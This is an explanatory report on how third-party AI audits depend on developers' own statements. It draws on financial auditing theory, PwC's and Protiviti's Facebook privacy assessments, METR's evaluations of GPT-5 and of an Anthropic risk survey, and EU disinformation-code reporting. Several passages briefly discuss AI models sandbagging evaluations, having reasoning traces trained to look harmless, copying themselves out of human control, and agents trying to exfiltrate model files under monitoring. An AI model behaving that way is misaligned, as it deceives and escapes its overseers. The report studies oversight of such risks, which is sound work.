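# Third-Party AI Audits That Rely on Developers' Own Reports

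## What a third-party audit adds to a developer's own account

In a third-party AI audit, an outside body examines an AI developer's safety claims, or the models and practices behind them. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish results. Outsiders have little way to check those results because unreleased models, test records and internal decisions stay inside the company, often for good reason. The company also earns money by releasing the models it vouches for. An auditor sees some of the confidential material and publicly reports what conclusion it supports.

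The organizations that do this work call themselves evaluators, assessors, reviewers or auditors, and this report calls them all auditors. Much of their evidence is self-report, meaning the statements, documents, test results and selections of data that the audited company supplies. How much an audit adds to that self-report depends on how the parties set up the audit, and it can add nothing.

### The parts of an audit

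Accountants defined the parts of an audit long before AI needed auditing. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*, in the 2021 handbook of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. In everyday terms, an audit needs a claim, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a reader.

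Suppose a developer claims that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The criterion is a rule, fixed before the audit, that sets what the auditor will measure, what evidence to use, and which results pass or fail. It might require that people using the model score no better on a set of laboratory questions than similar people using a search engine. The evidence is the scores and session records, and the conclusion is the auditor's written judgment on whether that evidence meets the criterion. The reader is someone who will act on that judgment, such as a customer, an insurer or a legislator. Under the IAASB rules, the audited company may be one of the readers but not the only one.

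If an audit has no criterion, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same scores without either being wrong. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, therefore has the requirements specified before the audit, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, expects a suitable criterion to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For AI, neutrality is the difficult quality to achieve, because developers often write the thresholds for their own models.

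An auditor can check the developer's measurements or make its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, calls the checking "confirmation" and the independent measuring "robustness". An auditor doing confirmation might rerun the developer's test with identical prompts and scoring, or might review the test's design to see whether it captures the danger. Rerunning a test exposes coding errors and odd sensitivities to wording, while a design review can find that a "bioweapons" test actually measures knowledge of textbook microbiology. But confirmation covers only what the developer chose to measure. An auditor who brings different tasks can find a risk that the developer never thought to test for, although the Frontier Model Forum concedes that these outside methods vary in quality.

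Three kinds of company document supply most of the raw material:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. As the Frontier Model Forum describes the usual process, the developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
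- A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. It often gives results with little detail on how the developer reached them.
- A risk report is a developer's own written assessment of the risks from its models. It carries the argument from the test results to a verdict on how much danger is left.

An auditor can take the criterion from the developer's framework, the evidence from its system card and the claim from its risk report. The auditor then contributes only the conclusion.

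### Who counts as a third party

ISO/IEC sorts assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that makes the product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product.

ISO/IEC classes an outside consultant's work as first-party if the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. Much of the outside help that AI developers receive is of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" as a function of third-party assessment, meaning that outside experts extend the developer's own testing team, for example by designing biology tests that the team lacks the knowledge to design itself. This work may well make the model safer, but it gives outside readers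 no independent check, so a developer that cites it as an external audit claims too much.

ISO/IEC classes regulators as second parties because they represent the public that uses the product, but writers on AI usually count government institutes as third parties.

Research organisations, most of them nonprofits, do much of the technical testing in third-party AI audits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks and AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology. Transluce studies AI systems and also helps set rules for auditing. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

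Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that this testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is direct evidence that outsiders can add to a developer's own account, though it doesn't show how many problems they missed.

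Consultancies and accounting firms make up the remaining group. Accenture, a consultancy, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accounting firms have long experience of judging company statements, including non-financial ones. The IAASB framework also covers statements about greenhouse gas emissions and compliance with the law. These firms mostly lack knowledge of AI. The framework lets an auditor rely on an outside expert, but the auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

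### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test measures something, such as how many tasks a model solves under given conditions. An audit judges evidence against a criterion, and that evidence may have nothing to do with a model's answers. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" for both activities. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous third-party work that does both, with deep access to non-public information.

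The paper also recommends that auditors examine whole companies. A model can pass every test while the company leaves it open to theft, or while staff use a less restricted version internally that no outsider has seen. The paper calls judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". To avoid it, an auditor has to look at computing hardware and governance (who may stop a release, and whether anyone ever has) as well as software. Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out assessments or want to see more of them. Their enthusiasm for a larger auditing industry should therefore get somewhat less weight, but the point about partial evidence still holds.

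Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by assurance, the degree of confidence that a conclusion justifies. At the lowest of four levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the organisation, and at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and say that levels three and four are not yet feasible, so by their account no AI audit today can rule out that a developer has seriously misled its auditor.

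### Discovering a breach and reporting it

What makes one audit better than another? DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, gave an answer for financial audits that Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, still count among the two most cited. Quality is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Written out:

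quality = P(discover) × P(report | discover)

The second term is the probability that the auditor reports a breach it has found. If an auditor finds half of all breaches and reports 60 percent of those, quality is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Out of 100 breaches, the public hears about 30. The auditor finds another 20 but doesn't report them, and nobody notices the remaining 50.

Because detection and candour are multiplied, an auditor's quality can't exceed the lower of the two. Perfect detection would raise this auditor's quality only to 0.6, and perfect candour only to 0.5. An auditor that never publishes bad news has a quality of zero, however skilled it is, and so does one that is willing to publish bad news but finds nothing.

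An auditor's quality also determines how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a breach that their own accounts leave out. An auditor of quality 0.3 exposes 6 of them. Assuming no false alarms, the other 14 receive clean reports along with the 80 developers that have no hidden breach. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a hidden breach is therefore 14 in 94, or about 15 percent, down from 20 percent before the audit. At a quality of 0.9, it would fall to about 2 percent. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) describes an auditor's reputation similarly, as something that leads readers to revise their estimate of the chance that a statement contains a serious error.

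DeAngelo expected large audit firms to do better, because a firm with many clients loses more business if people learn that it covered for one of them. Simunic and Stein found the connection between that threat and the chance of discovering a breach "very vague". Their criticism is fair, because fear for its reputation gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds, but only an indirect reason to look harder. DeAngelo's argument also doesn't apply easily to a specialist AI auditor, which has a handful of possible clients and depends heavily on each.

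Auditors do seem to fail both at discovering problems and at staying independent of the client. Rajgopal and colleagues classified the allegations in 141 enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and 153 investor lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. Accusers alleged a failure to gather enough competent evidence, which is a failure of discovery, in 200 cases and a lack of independence in 122. They alleged an inappropriate audit opinion, which can follow from either weakness, in 156 cases. These are allegations, most of which ended in settlements, and a sample of notorious audits can't be used to estimate how common bad audits are.

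Neither probability means anything without a criterion that separates a breach from an acceptable result, because the auditor would have nothing definite to discover. In financial auditing, accounting rules define most of that criterion before the audit begins. AI has no equivalent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a lack of technical standards for testing the most advanced capabilities, which makes results from different auditors hard to compare.

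Discovering a breach depends on the auditor's methods and access, where access means what the auditor may see, test and ask, and for how long. Reporting the breach depends on the auditor's independence. The opposite of independence is deference, which means accepting the company's account or wishes when the auditor's own evidence doesn't support doing so. A company can also weaken reporting by redaction, having findings removed from the report before publication. Public readers then don't see those findings, even if the auditor was frank in private. Discovery and reporting can also fail together. An auditor who hopes for another contract may decide not to look where a breach would be awkward to find, and then has no breach to report.

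### Promises without common rules

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), people who do this work described a field with no standards for how auditors and developers deal with each other or for what a report should include. Brundage and colleagues had described similar conditions in January, when contracts were negotiated individually, the public rarely saw their terms, and developers had substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

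Several auditors have tried to supply rules themselves by adopting AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions under which auditors disclose how they worked and what conflicts of interest they have. The standard does not bind developers. SecureBio noted in its disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model, as NPR reported, that an independent evaluation under AEF-1 often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI had agreed to five, and SecureBio got four.

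## How a developer's statement becomes an audit finding

An auditor with only four days, as SecureBio had for its work on Astra, can't check everything the developer tells it, so its report will include some of the developer's statements on trust. Readers need to know which ones, but they often can't tell because statements change as they pass from the people who did the work to the published report.

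### From a test log to a published sentence

Suppose a developer's safety team tries to get a new model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The team succeeds in 12 of 400 attempts, or 3 percent. It then adds a filter and makes 50 more attempts, all in English and on a version of the model from three weeks before release. None succeeds, and the team records the results in its test log.

The log is already incomplete. The team may have run out of time and dropped a promising line of attack, or an engineer may have noticed an odd answer and not recorded it. Later readers can't recover these facts from the paperwork.

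A manager then summarises the log for the system card: "After we added safeguards, our testers found no successful attacks." The sentence is true, but it omits the language, the model version and the number of attempts. If the filter did nothing, each attempt would still have a 97 percent chance of failing, and the chance of all 50 failing would be 0.97^50, or about 22 percent. Only someone with the log can work this out.

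The auditor reads the summary, discusses it with the manager on a call and writes in its own file, "Testing found no successful attacks." The note leaves out who did the testing, so a colleague who opens the file a week later may take the result for the auditor's own. In the public report, the colleague writes that the safeguards "are effective against chemical weapons misuse", although the result was about only one nerve agent.

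The developer may then comment on the draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. In practice, it is hard to allow the first without the second. If the auditor had kept the words "in English only", the developer could have asked to cut them as a needless technical detail, and the cut would have changed what a reader concludes.

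Nobody in this example lied. The auditor could have prevented most of the damage by asking for the log and noting the source of each fact in its file.

### Four grades of reliance

An auditor can rely on a developer's word to different degrees. Four grades describe the range.

| Grade | What the auditor does | With the nerve-agent claim | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated as stated | Passes on the developer's statement | Writes that the developer found no successful attacks | Anything in the statement |
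| Checked for consistency | Compares the statement with the developer's other statements | Finds the same result in the system card and the risk report | Any error that the developer repeats in each document |
| Corroborated from another source | Finds evidence that does not derive from the statement | Counts the attempts and their outcomes in the server records | The design of the test, and any error common to both sources |
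| Produced afresh | Makes its own measurement | Attacks the release version of the model with its own methods | The auditor's own mistakes, and whatever it did not test |

These grades apply to single findings, whereas the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose apply to a whole audit. One report can contain findings of all four grades, so a reader needs to know the grade of each important finding.

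Auditors can easily mistake a consistency check for corroboration. If one manager wrote both the system card and the risk report from the same summary, their agreement shows only that the manager copied accurately. An engineer who ran the test and speaks from memory is a separate source, and so is an outside contractor that kept its own notes. Company records can also corroborate a statement, especially if the auditor chooses which records to inspect. Consistency checks are still worth making because they take little effort and catch careless errors. A dishonest company must also keep several documents consistent to pass them.

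A developer may make its statement as an attestation, a formal declaration that something is true. The attestation gives the auditor a named person to hold responsible, but an auditor who cites it without checking whether it is true is still repeating the developer's statement.

Reviewing the design of a developer's test doesn't corroborate the result because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, the review can't catch mistakes that arise while the test is running. Rerunning the test can, but the auditor needs detailed documentation and a nearly identical version of the model, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. Auditors therefore tend to rerun only the tests whose results look surprising, matter most for safety or fall close to a threshold. The report's other results stay at a lower grade.

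A finding with a higher grade depends less on the company's word, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. An auditor with four days and a few simple attacks may estimate the strength of a model's safeguards less accurately than an internal team that has spent months on them. The auditor's failure to break the safeguards would be new but weak evidence that they work.

### What a clean report is worth

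How much an auditor relies on a developer's statements affects how often a developer with a hidden breach still receives a clean report. The earlier calculation assumed that auditors never raise false alarms, but a more realistic one allows for some.

Suppose 20 of the same 100 developers have a breach, and 95 percent of the 80 compliant ones, or 76, get a clean report. If the auditor mostly repeats what companies say, developers with a breach might also get a clean report 90 percent of the time, which is 18 of the 20. Of the 94 clean reports, 18 would then be wrong. The chance that a developer with a clean report has a breach would be 19 percent, barely below the 20 percent chance before the audit.

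Now suppose the auditor corroborates the important claims or tests them afresh, and only 20 percent of breaches pass. Four developers with a breach get a clean report, out of 80 clean reports in total, and the chance of a breach falls to 5 percent. In general:

P(breach | clean) = (p × m) / (p × m + (1 − p) × c)

Here p is the share of developers with a breach, m is the share of breaches that pass, and c is the share of compliant developers that get a clean report. If m equals c, the formula gives p, and the reader has learned nothing from the audit. An auditor that only repeats developers' statements comes close to this, because a developer unaware of its own breach will describe itself as a compliant one would.

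Weak checking also makes adverse reports less reliable. If the auditor misses 90 percent of breaches, it issues six adverse reports, two to developers with a breach and four to compliant ones, so only a third are correct. If it misses 20 percent, 16 of its 20 adverse reports are correct.

The same arithmetic shows why a second source has to be independent. Suppose one check misses half of all breaches. Ten developers with a breach then get clean reports, as do the 76 compliant ones, so a developer with a clean report has a 12 percent chance of having a breach. A second check that independently catches half of the remaining breaches lowers this to 6 percent, if it raises no new false alarms. If the second check only rereads the summary used in the first, the auditor's file lists two checks but the chance stays at 12 percent.

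### PwC's assessments of Facebook

These pass rates are assumptions, but in a real case from US privacy regulation, an auditor relied on a company's account and issued a clean report. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, charged Facebook with eight privacy violations, including deceptive claims about users' control over their data. According to FTC commissioner Christine Wilson (2019), the settlement required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its practices, set up a comprehensive privacy programme and obtain assessments of it from a qualified third party.

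FTC officials raised high expectations of these assessments. According to Gray's (2018) working paper, *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau promised that auditors would make sure companies were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies.

Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the largest accounting firms. In a letter to the FTC about the first assessment, Facebook (2013) reported that PwC spent fifteen weeks on site and held more than 65 meetings in person. But PwC spent that time testing Facebook's own description of itself. By the second assessment, according to Facebook (2015), nine assertions defined the privacy programme and 61 controls supported them. A control is a policy or procedure meant to reduce a risk, such as privacy training for new staff.

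Gray argues that such an assessment can be circular, because the auditor certifies a privacy programme on the basis of management's assertion that the programme is reasonable. She also warns that auditors use words like "test" loosely, so an "inquiry test" could consist of asking employees rote questions that restate management's claims. Gray had only heavily redacted assessments, so she could show what the wording permitted but not how PwC had questioned anyone. PwC (2017) listed observation and inspection as well as inquiry among its procedures, and inspecting records can corroborate a claim.

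Emails that the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained through a lawsuit show that PwC's assessment of Facebook used a consistency check instead of establishing how Facebook had handled the privacy effects of the companies it bought. In June 2015, FTC staff complained that PwC's report did not demonstrate "whether and how" Facebook had addressed those effects, and asked for PwC to verify this in detail for each company acquired.

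PwC replied to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded the letter. PwC wrote that it had read Facebook's explanation and found it consistent with its own understanding of the process. It added that it had excluded independently operated affiliates from the assessment, though it had tested controls where they used Facebook's systems. FTC staff had similar concerns about the next assessment. In July 2017 PwC answered that Facebook's latest description was consistent with the assessment report's description of the controls, and that it had tested those controls. The consistency added little, because both descriptions covered a programme that Facebook had designed and documented. Only the tests could provide independent support, and the public could not see their details.

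PwC's assessment covered the two years to 11 February 2017 and gave a clean opinion. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reproduced that opinion, which said Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. The end of the sentence limited the opinion by basing it on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". An accountant would notice that qualification, but many other readers would probably miss it.

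During those two years, in late 2015, Facebook learned that data about its users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. This became a major scandal in March 2018, which made the clean assessment an embarrassment. According to MIT Technology Review, it was not known whether Facebook had told PwC about the breach. If it hadn't, PwC may have missed the breach because it relied on management. If it had, PwC either judged that the breach did not affect its conclusion or failed to report something that did. A reader of the clean opinion can't tell which of these happened.

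Gray found a similar omission in an assessment of Google. The assessment covered a period that the FTC examined in a case about Google's conduct towards users of Apple's Safari browser, but the public version did not mention the matter. She adds that the FTC's privacy cases usually come from problems a company overlooked or didn't adequately disclose, and seldom from intentional wrongdoing. If she is right, even honest managers will give an auditor incomplete accounts, because they won't know about some of the problems.

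### The 2019 order and what followed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay 5 billion dollars to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. It neither admitted nor denied most of the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) added a requirement that no finding of an assessment may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations by" Facebook's management.

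The order bars an assessor from relying "primarily" on management, so the assessor may still use what managers say if it relies mostly on other evidence. The FTC's fact sheet on the order describes a weaker rule, under which the assessor may not rely "solely" on management. An assessor that took nine-tenths of its evidence from managers would comply with the fact sheet's rule but violate the order.

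Other terms dealt with the points at which information had been going missing:

- The assessor must name the specific evidence behind its findings, such as documents, samples and interviews, and explain why that evidence is sufficient.
- Facebook must disclose all material facts to the assessor and may not misrepresent any of them.
- When Facebook confirms that an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users in violation of its terms, it must report the incident to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Under this rule, nobody should have to ask whether the assessor knew about the next Cambridge Analytica.
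- The privacy programme and its assessments must also cover WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought in 2014.

The assessor must also sign a statement that it did not rely primarily on management. This is another self-report, but the FTC can check it because the assessor must keep its documents for five years and hand them over within ten days of a request, and may not withhold any as confidential. Facebook still selects the assessor, subject to approval by the FTC and a committee of independent directors.

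The first assessment under the new terms was very different from PwC's. Protiviti, a consulting firm, covered the six months to April 2021 in a report of more than 230 pages. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) reports that Protiviti based its evaluation on principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and stated that it had not relied on management's assertions. Protiviti judged the programme's overall design sound but found "gaps and weaknesses" and wrote that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific weaknesses before the public saw the summary.

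When Facebook (2021) forwarded the report to the FTC, it summarised the findings in its own letter. The letter opened with the "watershed moment" brought about by the order and the company's substantial investments, and presented the remaining problems as work needed to "mature and strengthen" the programme. It mentioned the gaps and weaknesses, so it wasn't false, but it was more favourable to Facebook than the report was. An auditor who reads only a company's summaries will tend to adopt the company's emphasis.

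The evidence doesn't show that the single sentence about management's assertions caused the change, because the assessor, the criteria, the disclosure duties and the programme itself all changed at about the same time. Facebook had rebuilt the programme from scratch, and a six-month-old programme is likely to have gaps whoever assesses it. The case does show that an assessor of Facebook's privacy programme could report serious shortcomings under rules that required independent evidence.

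In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had not fully complied with the order, and it cited the assessor's findings as evidence of substantial risks to the public. The agency wanted to stop Meta from making money from children's data. Meta replied that it had spent "vast resources" on an "industry-leading" privacy programme (Insurance Journal, 2023).

### The assurances behind METR's GPT-5 evaluation

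AI auditors face the same problem with fewer legal powers. In August 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that used both METR's own measurements and OpenAI's statements, and METR told readers which was which.

METR asked whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and operating outside human control, or by sabotaging AI companies. It judged all of these unlikely. Its main evidence came from new tests in which GPT-5 attempted software tasks, and METR compared the results with how long skilled people need for such work. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about one hour to nearly four and a half hours.

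Those scores would understate the danger if the model had deliberately performed badly. METR could look for signs of this in the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. But a developer can train a model in ways that make its traces look harmless, and clean traces would then prove little. METR could not observe how OpenAI had trained GPT-5, so it asked OpenAI for assurances about the model, including on matters that affected whether it could trust the traces.

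METR listed these assurances in its report and said that its conclusion depended partly on them. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text before publication. METR generated its own task results but repeated the assurances as stated. Its verdict needed both, so it can't be better supported than the weaker of the two.

Small doubts about individual assurances can add up to a larger doubt about the conclusion. If a conclusion requires four assurances to be true, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. Assurances from one company are unlikely to be fully independent, since an honest and well-informed source will tend to be right about all of them. The true figure would then lie between 81 and 95 percent.

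METR separated the two kinds of evidence, so a reader who distrusts OpenAI can discount the verdict and still use the measurement. PwC also disclosed that it relied on management, but in a phrase at the end of a long technical sentence.

### Bodies that collect developers' answers

Some organisations gather statements from many developers and publish them in a common format. Readers can mistake the result for an audit because it carries the name of a reputable outside body.

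The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University and other institutions launched in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as where their training data comes from and how much energy training uses. For the 2024 edition, the researchers invited developers to submit reports about themselves, and 14 did. The researchers award a point when a developer discloses enough to address the question, but they don't check that the disclosure is true. A false energy figure could earn the same point as a correct one.

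The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 project that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025, developers have been able to answer a common questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so a reader can be confident that a company gave an answer, but not that the company does what the answer describes.

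Although both bodies repeat developers' statements, they make an auditor's work easier. When companies answer the same questions, an auditor can compare developers, notice which questions a company avoided and check this year's answers against last year's. A published answer also gives the auditor a specific claim to test. But a developer's score or submission is not outside confirmation of its safety claims, because both are based on the developer's own statements.

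### What only the developer can report

An auditor that refused every self-report would learn less. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments can't replace the work of internal teams, who have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. The argument is sound, although the Forum represents developers, who have an interest in making it. An engineer may know that a test failed because of a faulty server, or that the team tried a risky training method and abandoned it. An outsider who doesn't know to ask about these things may never find them in the records.

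Statements about what did not happen are especially hard to check from outside. An auditor who wanted to confirm that nobody trained a model on its test questions would need all of the training data and a way to know that it was complete. Asking the developer takes much less work, and if the answer later turns out to be false, there is at least a record of who said what.

That record is worth more when a false statement carries a penalty. Under the 2019 order, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies. The majority of FTC commissioners explained that a false certification would expose him and the company's compliance officers to personal liability, including civil and criminal penalties (FTC, 2019). A manager who risks prosecution has a strong reason to ask questions before signing. In a voluntary AI evaluation, a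 developer's false assurance to an auditor carries a penalty only if a contract or a law imposes one.

Liability deters deliberate lies more than it prevents false statements made in ignorance. The same order allows Zuckerberg to rely on his own knowledge, on certifications from knowledgeable staff and on summaries of internal reviews and incident reports. If a team leaves a problem out of its summary, he can sign a false certificate in good faith. An auditor that must rely on an attestation should therefore get it from the person who did the work, and it should state a fact specific enough to be proved wrong. If the engineer who ran the training states that nobody used the auditor's test questions in it, that is better evidence than a chief executive's assurance that the company trains its models responsibly.

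## Audits without agreed criteria, and what written criteria change

A statement helps an auditor most when someone could prove it wrong, and that applies to promises as well as factual claims. Suppose a developer writes in its safety framework, "We closely monitor our AI agents and respond promptly to dangerous behaviour." That sentence could describe a company where a hundred people read the agents' activity logs around the clock, or one where a single employee looks at a dashboard once a week. An auditor would find some monitoring at either company and couldn't show that either had broken its promise.

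### Rewriting a vague promise

To make the promise auditable, the developer has to settle six things before the audit starts.

| Element | Question it answers | The rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What does the promise cover? | Every AI agent, released or not, that can run code on the developer's internal systems between January and March 2027 |
| Measure | What does the auditor count? | The share of staged violations, such as an agent trying to copy model files to an outside server, that reach a human reviewer within one hour |
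| Threshold | How much is enough? | A detection rate of at least 90 percent |
| Evidence | What shows it? | 200 violations that the auditor designs and plants without warning the monitoring staff, with alert times taken from server records |
| Decision rule | How does the evidence become a verdict? | The developer passes only if the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval is above 90 percent, which takes 189 detections |
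| Date fixed | When did the parties agree on all this? | 1 December 2026; later changes need a written reason and don't apply to this audit |

The decision rule is the easiest of these to forget. Suppose the monitoring system catches 184 of the 200 staged violations, or 92 percent. The developer can point out that this exceeds the 90 percent threshold. A sceptical auditor can answer that the confidence interval runs from about 87 to 95 percent, so the true rate may well be below the threshold. Both calculations are correct, but under the rule in the table the developer fails, because it must prove that it meets the threshold. Under the opposite rule, where the developer passes unless the auditor proves a shortfall, even 175 detections would be enough.

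The object and the date protect the result from later reinterpretation. After seeing 184 detections, the developer might decide that the promise covered only released models, or that an alert after 90 minutes is prompt enough. Its managers could do this without being dishonest, because people who know which result they need tend to find good reasons for the interpretation that produces it.

No criterion can show that a system that catches 90 percent of attempts is safe enough. If agents make 50 real attempts a year, five get through, and someone has to judge whether that is tolerable. A written threshold at least lets outsiders see that judgment and dispute it.

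Official guidance is better on how to measure AI systems than on how to judge the results. *Best Practice*, which nine countries and the European Union produced through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers tests that a computer can grade. Auditors who follow it establish why they are testing, define precisely what they are measuring and state what they have left out, all before they run any tests. But the network excluded the interpretation of results from the guidance, so auditors who follow it get a well-defined number without a rule for what it means.

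### A survey that could not support its conclusion

Anthropic faced this problem in its risk report of February 2026. The company argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of the tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

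METR reviewed the argument at Anthropic's invitation and found that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would all have ticked that box. The survey had an object and a measure, but no threshold that matched the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the answers were compatible with any risk from zero to 50 percent, so they couldn't establish that conclusion.

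Anthropic's handling of the answers made matters worse. Five of the 16 participants first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In correspondence, it told METR that one of the five had never directly said so. METR considered the published sentence inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that the company would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and in one table they were asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

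METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR recommended adding an answer option such as "<1% chance", or letting staff write in any percentage.

METR had also defined its ratings for the issues it found. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the report's key conclusion, while a "critical" issue makes METR disagree with that conclusion. A reader who sees several significant issues and no critical ones therefore knows that METR found some claims uncertain but did not reject the key conclusion. Without these definitions, Anthropic and its critics could have disagreed over whether the review was an endorsement or a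 condemnation.

### Europe's disinformation code before and after indicators

The European Union asked the same companies to report on disinformation first without set indicators and then with them, so the two sets of reports can be compared. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. Their promises included closing fake accounts and cutting off advertising money to sites that spread falsehoods, and they published reports on their own progress.

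In 2020 ERGA, the group of Europe's national media regulators, assessed how the platforms were carrying out the code and found their reports too general to check. The platforms often gave figures for Europe as a whole, which national regulators could not use, and supplied little of the underlying data. The European Commission reached a similar view that September, criticising the lack of shared definitions and of common indicators for judging whether the measures worked. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the activity the platforms reported complied with the code.

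The signatories agreed a stronger version of the code in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. For many measures, the new code lists figures a platform must report, country by country where possible, and questions it must answer in words. The first reports in this format appeared in February 2023. Google reported that it had kept more than 13 million euros of advertising revenue from reaching spreaders of disinformation in the third quarter of 2022. TikTok reported removing more than 800,000 fake accounts in the same period. Twitter supplied so little data that the Commission publicly criticised the company, which left the code a few months later.

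The indicators clearly changed what the companies disclosed. They also made a poor report easy to recognise, since anyone could see which boxes Twitter had left empty. But Google's 13 million euros could be most of the money at stake or a small part of it, because the code required that figure but not the total. The code also set no level that would count as success. The media researchers Mündges and Park reviewed the platforms' reports in *But did they really?* (2024) and found that the companies had complied only in part, with answers that were often incomplete or irrelevant.

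Readers learned more from an outside measurement. The 2022 code also called for indicators of the amount of disinformation on each service, and the company TrustLab tested some in Poland, Slovakia and Spain in 2023. It searched six platforms for terms that tend to turn up false claims and had reviewers assess the results. About 43 percent of the sampled content on Twitter was misinformation or disinformation, compared with about 8 percent on YouTube. Because of how the search terms were chosen, the figures don't describe an ordinary user's feed. They do allow a comparison between platforms that self-reported removals could not, because TrustLab measured every platform in the same way.

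The code's weakness was that signing it remained voluntary. By early 2025, the platforms had withdrawn from 31 percent of the measures they had signed up to, according to a count by Democracy Reporting International. When written criteria are voluntary, a company can drop the ones it expects to do badly on.

### Platforms that supply their own benchmarks

Since July 2025 the disinformation code has counted as a code of conduct under the EU's Digital Services Act, and platforms that sign it must be audited on whether they follow it. Article 37 of the Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

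The law requires these audits, but many of the duties they cover are loosely worded. Article 16, for example, requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". The Act doesn't define "timely" as a number of hours. Under the Commission's audit rules, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor remains responsible for the criteria it applies and can reject a benchmark as too lax, but it has no official number to use instead.

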